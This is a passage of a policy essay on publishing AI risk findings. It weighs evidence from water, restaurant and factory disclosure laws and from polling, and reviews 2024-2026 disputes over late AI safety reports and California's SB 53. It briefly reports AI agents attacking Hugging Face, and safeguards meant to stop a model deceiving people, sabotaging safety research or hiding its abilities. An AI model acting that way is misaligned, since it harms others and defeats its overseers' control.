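| Before the study, researchers publish their plans, the risks and the expected benefits | Before release, the developer publishes the threshold, the conclusion and its reasons for going ahead |
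| Afterwards, they publish the results | The developer reports what harm M has done since its release |
| An independent committee monitors the data | An outside body tracks incidents involving M |
| If a board refuses to approve a study, the sponsor must promptly tell the FDA and any other board reviewing an equivalent one | If one regulator rejects M, the developer must tell the others |

The FDA's rule on emergency research is probably the best answer to the claim that secrecy does not harm non-users. When the FDA allowed some of these studies to proceed without individual consent, it required more public disclosure to compensate, so under the rule people's inability to consent does not justify leaving them uninformed.

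But a community that has been consulted hasn't necessarily agreed. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* describes the procedure as one in which "in essence the community 'consents'", but the rule requires consultation, not a vote, and the ethics board makes the decision. For M, a regulator would still need authority from a legislature.

The rule also assumes that the people at risk stand to gain. The heart patients may die without help, and the treatment might save them. Most of the town's residents are in no such danger, and the people who benefit most from M may live somewhere else. Applied literally, the rule would therefore forbid the release of M and nearly every other consumer product.

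Patients or their relatives can also end the patient's participation without penalty once they are told about the study. Residents have no equivalent right unless the regulator can take M off the market. A hospital can consult the people of one city, but M's risks may extend to countries whose governments have no say in its release.

Publishing M's results might help someone carry out an attack, which isn't a concern when publishing the risks of a heart treatment, so the developer would sometimes have to describe the target vaguely or wait for a repair. Frontier models also come out too often for most towns to want a meeting about each one. A regulator could instead consult people once a year about the thresholds, then publish whether each new model is below them.

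## Whether publishing risk findings changes behaviour, debate and trust

If a regulator published whether each AI model was below a danger threshold, the people at risk would know more, but they might not be safer. People who favour publication expect developers to behave better when outsiders can see their results. Supporters of proxy oversight think officials can achieve much the same result in private, and supporters of tiered disclosure think a public summary provides most of the benefit. The most useful evidence comes from older laws that made water suppliers, restaurants and factories publish bad news about themselves.

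### Water quality reports

In 1996 Congress required American water suppliers to give their customers a yearly report listing any violations of drinking water standards. The suppliers already had to report violations to the state, so the law helps to show what changes when the public learns what officials already know. This is the main point on which supporters of publication and supporters of proxy oversight disagree.

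*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, by Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, covers 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail households a report on their drinking water, while smaller ones only had to make it available. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead estimate that mailing the reports cut the large suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 percent, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

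A later national study by Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, covered more than 46,000 suppliers. It matched suppliers serving more than 500 people, which had to publish a report, with similar but smaller ones, which only had to provide it on request, and compared how each group's violations changed after the law took effect. Publication cut health violations by about a third, to about 80 a year per thousand suppliers instead of an expected 119, and the effect lasted for at least the four years examined. There was only weak evidence that mailing the report reduced violations further, so the requirement to publish seems to have mattered more than the format.

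Customers probably didn't cause the improvement by buying water elsewhere, because nearly every supplier is a local monopoly and people drink only a tiny share of the water they buy. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected political pressure. But in the national study the effect hardly varied with customers' income, race or party, and the economists now think suppliers more likely improved their own processes while preparing the reports. Embarrassment would also fit the results, since a manager may hate publishing a violation no matter who reads it.

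The violation data have gaps. Government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76 percent of health violations to the EPA. Earlier research had also found suppliers sampling their water in ways that avoided detecting violations, and Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the records were on paper. Some of the recorded improvement may therefore reflect changes in sampling or reporting rather than cleaner water.

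### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County restaurants began posting letter grades from their health inspections in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grading, often after the hospital figure was cited in debate.

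Later research casts doubt on that figure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that admissions were already falling before grading began, from a peak caused by a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California. The original method produced the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had never introduced grades. With those counties as the comparison, the original model showed a fall of about 24 percent in Los Angeles. When the researchers added a term the model had left out, the estimate became a rise of about 2 percent, indistinguishable from no change.

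In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) say the decline is still clear when they compare Los Angeles with central and northern California. They suggest that grading may also have improved hygiene in nearby counties, although Ho and colleagues had tested for this and found no significant sign of it. Ho's team did not re-examine the findings about hygiene scores and customers.

Other research also suggests that diners respond to warnings. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting the scores cut purchase intentions by 12 percent for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. An explicit alert cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent and made a restaurant less likely to get a second alert.

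Diners can protect themselves from an unsafe restaurant by eating elsewhere, which puts pressure on the restaurant to improve. Customers could put similar pressure on the developer of an AI agent that deletes its users' files. They have less reason to leave over Model M's water-plant result, because switching chatbots wouldn't protect them.

A grade is also useful only if inspections distinguish between restaurants and give consistent results. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. He found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a New York restaurant's score in one year barely predicted its later scores. A published list of AI models would be similarly uninformative if every developer could report "below threshold", or if the result changed whenever someone repeated the test.

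### Factories and toxic chemicals

Since 1987, American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The EPA publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective environmental tools. But nobody had tracked these releases before, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

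Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found that much of the fall in oil refineries' toxic releases was a by-product of ordinary regulation, because equipment installed to meet limits on other air pollutants also reduced toxic releases. Earlier studies had credited investors, because the share prices of heavy polluters fell when the EPA published the figures. But the figures for every company came out on the same day, so unrelated news that day could have moved all the shares together. After Bui corrected for this, the effect on oil companies' share prices was no longer significant. She thinks that if disclosure had any effect, it was most likely because state and local governments used the data to regulate more strictly.

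*Information Disclosure Policy* found that what state governments did with the data also mattered. States that only circulated the figures saw fewer pounds of chemicals released but little change in health risks, while states that processed the data saw the risks fall significantly. Pounds can fall while danger rises, for example if a factory releases 1,000 fewer pounds of a mild chemical but 10 more pounds of one that is 500 times as toxic. Its total falls by 990 pounds, but the danger rises by as much as if it had released another 4,000 pounds of the mild chemical. A developer could likewise improve M's score on a published test without making real water plants any safer.

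Companies also vary in how they respond to disclosure. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell examined which factories improved after the list of reportable chemicals was expanded. Factories improved more if they were privately held or close to their headquarters or sister plants. Large factories improved less than small ones in places with few other factories, perhaps because a dominant local employer can ignore its neighbours. Frontier AI developers are large companies with few rivals, so they may also respond weakly to disclosure.

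Two more recent studies are more favourable to disclosure. Tomar (2023) found that American facilities cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9 percent after the government began publishing emissions data, apparently because managers could compare their own facilities with others. Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found that factories' toxic emissions fell when states passed or strengthened freedom-of-information laws, mainly in places with more corruption and laxer environmental policies. This suggests that a right to request information can matter even if few people use it, which would weaken the case for exempting AI developers' confidential filings from records requests, as some state AI laws do.

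### The case against mandated disclosure

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think governments should largely give up on mandated disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they review research on loans, medical consent, contracts and other fields, and conclude that disclosure regularly fails to improve people's decisions. The people it is meant to help know the least about the subject, so they are the least able to use complicated information about it.

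People may still overlook a disclosure form that is clearly written. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a mortgage form that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed. It did well in experiments, but borrowers receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms. Each new disclosure can take attention away from the others, and no agency is responsible for the whole stack.

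They also argue that disclosure can leave people worse off. A company can defend an oppressive contract term by showing that it disclosed the term as required. Legislators can require a disclosure, consider the problem solved and never pass a more effective law. In M's case, the developer might publish its risk summary and later argue that it had warned everyone, and the legislature might see no need to require safeguards.

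Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not prescribe a general replacement for mandated disclosure, although some readers take their argument as a case for liability or direct regulation. They think that sometimes "nothing necessarily needs to replace something that doesn't work." They also think that some bans are inevitable, that people often want advice rather than data, and that very simple ratings can help.

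Ryan Bubb, another law professor, accepts much of this in *TMI?* (2015) but rejects a general presumption against disclosure. He would test each requirement and keep those that work. Before the United States required nutrition labels on food, for instance, makers of salad dressing usually labelled only the low-fat kinds. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once every bottle had a label. Shoppers had apparently not treated a missing label as a bad sign, and users of AI products may not treat a missing safety report as one either.

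Bubb is also wary of warnings designed to frighten people. Using survey data, he calculates that only 41.5 percent of smokers underestimated their risk of dying from smoking, so a frightening label would either worsen the others' estimates or fail to improve them. An accurate number can correct both people who underestimate a risk and people who overestimate it. A headline that M "can poison cities" might alarm someone who already expects the worst, while "3 of 20 attempts on a simulated plant" might calm them a little.

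But Bubb agrees that when a regulator knows what most people should choose, a ban or standard often works better than disclosure, and its effects are easier to predict. If everyone agreed that a model with M's abilities needed safeguards, a law requiring them would protect the town more reliably than a safety report.

The critique applies most strongly to putting risk findings in a chatbot's terms of service, and less to publishing them for engineers, journalists and legislators, who read such documents as part of their jobs. Charles Howland argues in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015) that many of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticisms fall short for environmental, health and safety disclosures other than product warnings.

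Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that expert intermediaries can do their work without disclosure mandates. That may be true of people who review restaurants or toasters, because they can buy the product and try it, but an outside tester can't buy a version of M without safeguards.

### Secrecy and trust

Secrecy can make information seem better than it is. The psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd tested this in three experiments for *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In the first, people who recommended how to respond to foreign political candidates gave more weight to information described as secret than to public information.

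In another experiment, psychologists used two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Participants rated the papers more highly when the researchers presented them as secret. In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the psychologists report that people also tend to think a national security decision is wiser when it is based on secret information, even if the information is identical.

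If this holds for AI, people might trust a classified NSA benchmark more than the same benchmark published on AISI's website. Officials would then gain trust by hiding the evidence that could show whether they deserved it. Partial secrecy may have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that selective disclosures by unnamed officials can raise support for military action because people infer that it will succeed.

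Public tolerance of secrecy depends on the reason for it. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* randomly varied the government's justification in an experiment on international talks. Participants generally disliked secret negotiations, but they were more tolerant when secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely than when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. That gives officials an incentive to cite security even when they mainly fear embarrassment.

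These experiments all concern foreign policy, where most people expect some secrets. Consumers may be more suspicious when a company hides test results about its own product. They may also distrust government secrecy about AI, since most Americans doubt that government policies will ensure appropriate use of the technology, according to CBS News.

### What people tell pollsters about AI testing

Large majorities of Americans say they want AI test results published. When the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about several regulations in June 2026, 90 percent of Democrats and 88 percent of Republicans supported disclosure (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026).

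Other polls asked about the testing itself. The AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised the coalition letter about the White House framework, polled Republican voters for The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release.

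| Poll | Choice or wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Companies must "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems" | 89% support |
| Verasight | Review "by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | 89% support |
| Verasight | Federal power to block a system "if it is found to pose a risk" | 80% support |
| AI Policy Institute | Required or voluntary review before release | Nearly three to one for required review |
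| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing or neither | 71%, 17% and 12% of Republican voters |
| Gallup | Who should conduct safety tests | 72% say independent experts |

The Verasight question about disclosure mentions no drawbacks, and people might have answered differently if they had been told that some results could help an attacker. The word "results" could also mean anything from M's conclusion to its attack commands. Disclosure and independent review each had 89 percent support, so at least 78 percent of people must have supported both. The poll shows that people like the main safeguards, but it doesn't show which one they would give up if they had to choose.

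### How much AI companies disclose

Public support hasn't made AI companies very open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including the data, the risks and the effects on society. The average was 40, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall from the year before. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Neither shared anything about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

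The index is a small test of whether publishing scores changes behaviour. The average rose by 21 points between the first two editions, and all eight developers that appeared in both improved. Companies may have been responding to the prospect of a bad score, but the later fall in the average suggests that the pressure didn't last. The averages are only roughly comparable because the set of companies changes between editions.

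Stanford CRFM found that companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than those selling to consumers or to both. Corporate buyers may ask harder questions, or companies that want corporate customers may see openness as good marketing. The comparison is rough because only two of the companies sold mainly to consumers, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary users to force developers to publish risk findings.

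### Applying the older results to AI

The water studies are the best evidence that publication can add to official oversight. But the water suppliers were reporting violations of legal limits that applied to all of them, whereas AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds and tests. Publication would probably improve AI safety more if a regulator first set common thresholds and tests.

No water supplier wants more bacteria in its water, but an AI developer may be pleased to announce that M is good at hacking, because security companies will pay for that ability. Publishing every developer's hacking scores could therefore start a competition for the highest score. Comparison between companies seems to have reduced greenhouse gas emissions, but in that competition it would make models more dangerous. Publishing how often each model's safeguards fail would give companies a better measure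 to compete on.

None of the studies of water, restaurants or factories measured whether criminals exploited the published information, so they provide little evidence about the main risk of publishing AI findings. They also measured violations, illness and emissions rather than the quality of public debate. The evidence on debate is mostly anecdotal, such as the outside report that corrected the accepted explanation of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

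### A trial of publication

A regulator could measure both the benefits and harms of publication by varying when it publishes. Suppose it holds a large number of findings about flaws that AI models have discovered in commercial software. It would first remove any finding that was clearly too dangerous to publish or too urgent to hold back. For the rest, it would privately warn the software's maker at once, then choose at random whether to publish a summary after 30 days or six months. It would record how soon the maker repaired each flaw, whether the AI developer strengthened its model's safeguards, and whether anyone exploited the flaw.

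Suppose 60 percent of flaws were still unrepaired after 90 days without publication, and publication reduced that to 40 percent. That would be a one-third reduction, the same as in the national water study, and the regulator would need about 200 findings for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A trial of that size is realistic for software flaws now that AI finds so many, but not for biological weapons, where there are too few findings and a single mistake could be catastrophic. Even with 200 findings, successful attacks might be too rare to count reliably.

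Trust needs a different experiment, one that measures whether people trust good tests more than bad ones. Researchers could write two accounts of M's water-plant test, one describing 200 attempts on a realistic plant and the other describing 20 attempts on a plant that still used its default password. Some participants would read one of the full accounts, some a public summary of it, and some only a statement that officials had reviewed the secret evidence and were satisfied. If people who read the summaries trusted the better test more, the summaries would be helping them judge the tests' quality. If people trusted the officials' statement more than the full account of the bad test, secrecy would be leading them to trust poor work more than they should.

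## Public and legislative reaction to AI models released without safety reports, 2024 to 2026

AI developers promised to publish safety reports when no law required them to. Some then released models with a late or brief report, or none at all. Researchers, campaigners and some politicians objected, but there is little sign that customers did.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made that July. In one, the companies agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.

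The commitment covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, which at the time meant more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals. Companies had to publish results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and the text set no deadline.

Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them. The companies promised "public transparency" about how they assess and manage severe risks, unless publication would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They also promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. In the UK government's announcement, Ben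 Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI said he expected the commitments to help the public judge individual companies.

The Seoul text set no deadline for publication and let each company decide what was too sensitive to publish. A developer could therefore publish a report months after releasing a model and still argue that it had met its commitment.

### The contested releases

The best-known dispute is about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on March 25, 2025, and within days offered it to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune on April 9, reported that critics thought Google had broken its promises.

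According to TIME, Google's head of product for Gemini said on April 3 that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model went into full production. Google published the first model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety, and added details of specific tests on April 28.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Developer's explanation | Response |
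|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024, after 87 days | Said at launch that the model rated no higher than medium risk | Senators asked about OpenAI's safety practices in general |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | After 22 days | Said it had done "rigorous safety testing" | Journalists later cited it as a similar case |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | Brief card after 22 days, test details after 34 | The release was "experimental" | A protest and a letter from UK parliamentarians |
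| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | A brief model card | None found | Criticism from safety researchers |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | "Not a frontier model" | Criticism in the press |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | A card dated August 20, after 42 days | None found | Criticism from researchers at rival companies |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | With the release | The company's safety rules were "ambiguous" | An alleged breach of California's SB 53 |

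The date of the Grok 4 report is slightly uncertain, because TIME reported on August 29 that xAI had still not released one.

Of these explanations, OpenAI's for GPT-4.1 fits the promises best. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, the company argued that its reasoning models, such as o3, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Both sets of commitments cover only frontier models, so OpenAI may not have had to publish a report. But a weaker model isn't necessarily safer. According to the TechCrunch article *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*, an outside study later suggested that GPT-4.1 might be less aligned than OpenAI's earlier models, meaning less likely to behave as its developer intended.

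Google's explanation is harder to accept because it was offering Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone with a free account. A company might reasonably delay a full report while only a few thousand volunteers try an early version.

### Who objected

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask how the company would meet its White House commitments. OpenAI had not yet published a safety report for GPT-4o, but the senators were responding to press reports about the company's testing and its treatment of staff, not to the missing report.

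Researchers at competing companies criticized Grok 4 most bluntly. In July 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Both companies would gain if customers avoided Grok, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report three months earlier. Marks acknowledged that other developers, including Anthropic, had problems with their release practices.

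The largest organised objection came from PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI. About 60 people joined its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office at the end of June 2025. On August 29 its British branch, PauseAI UK, published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the company's head. Sixty parliamentarians had signed it by then, and the number later rose to 63.

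The signatories asked Google to do three things:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models
- say which government agencies and independent testers examined each model, and when

The bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public for feedback on what happens when the brakes fail.

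Only 14 of the 63 parliamentarians were members of the House of Commons, about 2 percent of its 650 seats. Another 22 sat in the House of Lords, and 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The term "parliamentarians" therefore slightly overstates the support, though the group came from more than ten parties and included a former defence secretary.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told Fortune and TIME that its models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google also told TIME that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, though most readers would take the earlier statement to mean that the institute had tested the model before the public got it.

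The letter's complaint about outside testers was stronger than its complaint about the delay, because the Seoul text called for companies to explain how outsiders took part but set no date for publishing reports. Google's April document mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. The company named three, along with the AI Security Institute, only when TIME asked about the letter.

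According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a member of the British Parliament asked in July whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest safety framework, but she didn't say whether Google had complied.

### The argument that nobody was harmed

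Google and OpenAI both said they had tested their products before release. If so, a late report didn't change the product, and people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025 were as safe as they would have been with a model card. In their letter, the parliamentarians didn't identify an attack or injury that an earlier report would have prevented.

Two of the safety reports published late contained serious warnings. Google disclosed in its model card that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Google thought a revised version might, within months, cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI warned in its report on Deep Research that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes both companies'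 warnings.

People who defend computer networks or watch for biological threats therefore learned of these warnings at least three weeks after the products went on sale. The delay probably did little damage, because both companies were warning mainly about their next models. But outsiders couldn't have known that in advance, and a company could delay publishing more serious findings in the same way.

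During the delay, outsiders also couldn't see what Google's tests had found or judge whether they were any good. Transformer complained that for weeks it was unclear whether Google had tested the model at all. That complaint is slightly unfair, because Google said nine days after the release that it had.

The companies' argument also makes the delay harder to excuse. If Google had finished its tests by March 25, it could have published a page of conclusions that day and the details later. A developer in a close race may not want to wait for a full report, but a short summary would have taken Google very little effort.

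### Whether the backlash reached the public

Most objectors were researchers, campaigners, journalists who cover AI, or politicians whom campaigners had contacted. PauseAI says its volunteers emailed their representatives to ask them to sign the letter.

Customers don't seem to have left. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by at least a third between February and early December 2026, a period that began with the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and included the Hugging Face attack. Growth might have been faster without these events, but a large boycott would probably have shown up in the user numbers. Most Americans tell pollsters that companies should publish their safety tests, but no election is known to have been decided by the issue.

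Another problem with Grok drew a much stronger reaction. People used it to make sexual images of others without their consent, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI demanding that it stop this, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. Victims could recognise themselves in the images, whereas a missing safety report has no such victims and goes unnoticed by anyone who has never heard of these reports.

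The public may still care about what the reports contain. If Model M's developer published its water-plant result a month late, residents of the town downstream might be furious about the result and barely notice the delay.

### What influenced the state laws

In 2024, well before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their models and publish redacted safety records, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. The group published its final report in June 2025. The next month, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, added many of the report's recommendations to SB 53.

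Supporters of SB 53 talked more about companies' promises than about any particular release. Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said it would turn developers' voluntary commitments into law. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, used almost the same words. In the TechCrunch interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, the senator said people shouldn't trust the industry "to regulate itself or make voluntary commitments".

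The committee's staff came closest to mentioning the late reports. They wrote that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth", which can make some models look safer than others just because their developers disclosed less, but their discussion of transparency doesn't name a late or missing report. In the TechCrunch article on SB 53, the link between the bill and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 was the reporter's own. Newsom, too, credited the experts' report when he signed the bill, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).

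The missing reports probably helped the bill by showing that companies could interpret their promises loosely. But according to the documents, the credit belongs to the promises and the experts.

There is better evidence that published findings influenced the bill. The committee's staff quoted the warnings from Google and OpenAI to show that developers already measured their models against danger thresholds. Wiener then agreed to amendments that would make developers publish those thresholds and disclose when a model crossed one. Google's model card therefore affected the bill through its contents rather than its late release. Legislators later dropped the requirement to disclose a crossed threshold.

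Industry groups pushed for less disclosure. At the July 2025 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce argued that detailed publication would expose developers' safety procedures to "bad actors". TechNet, a technology trade group, raised concerns about trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee still approved the bill 9 to 0.

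By September the bill no longer required developers to publish their assessments of models they used only internally. Developers would instead send those assessments confidentially to the state's emergency office. The final law also omitted the independent audits that the committee had added in July. Anthropic's representative supported the revised bill at a second hearing, while the industry groups still wanted changes. The committee approved it again, this time by 12 to 1, according to CalMatters.

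Adam Billen of Encode AI told the September hearing that SB 53 would be the first law to hold companies to their public promises. It does so in a limited way, because developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", as the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in July. They must then publish and follow those protocols.

The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act introduced it in early March 2025, before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, so the bill can't have begun as a reaction to that model. The version that passed that June set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, which a later amendment cut to $1 million. While the bill awaited the governor's signature, MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in two large states might be harder for the federal government to override. That gave New York a reason, unrelated to missing safety reports, to copy California. The drafters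 of Illinois's SB 315 seem to have borrowed from California too.

### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a safety report in early February. Altman said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a model without the special safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework calls for at that model's risk level. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. If so, OpenAI might have violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish.

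OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

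The dispute is good evidence for publication. Outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both its rules and its safety report, which anyone could compare. But they couldn't settle the dispute, because they lacked the full test results on the model's independence and only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53. His office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so the public couldn't find out whether the state was investigating.

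Nine months later, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing the company of failing to follow its own internal policies. The accusation resembles a claim under SB 53, but he relied on unfair competition and nuisance law. He may have found those laws easier to use, because SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks and the attack did far less damage.

The attack also changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen the law in August 2026. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. Neither change would by itself give the public more test results.

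Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the costs could give OpenAI a "moat" against smaller competitors, but said the protections might be necessary anyway. OpenAI itself had warned a year earlier that new companies often can't absorb such costs.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Members of Congress have proposed national rules, but Congress hasn't passed any that would require developers to publish dangerous-capability results. In December 2023, before any of the releases in the table, Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have had the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers disclose about their models. The bill died without a vote. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation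 Act, which would send advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing and so do more for official oversight than for publication.

Other politicians have tried to stop the states from acting. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

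xAI has also gone to court to challenge a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law violates its right to free speech, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law after finding that xAI was unlikely to win on any of these points, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

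The case could still affect safety reports. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if a court applied the strictest free speech test and struck down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk. California could reply that it has a stronger reason to make companies disclose dangers than to make them describe their training data. If that argument failed, the public might have to rely on voluntary promises again. The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they intended to keep them only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so they might disagree about whether the commitments still applied.
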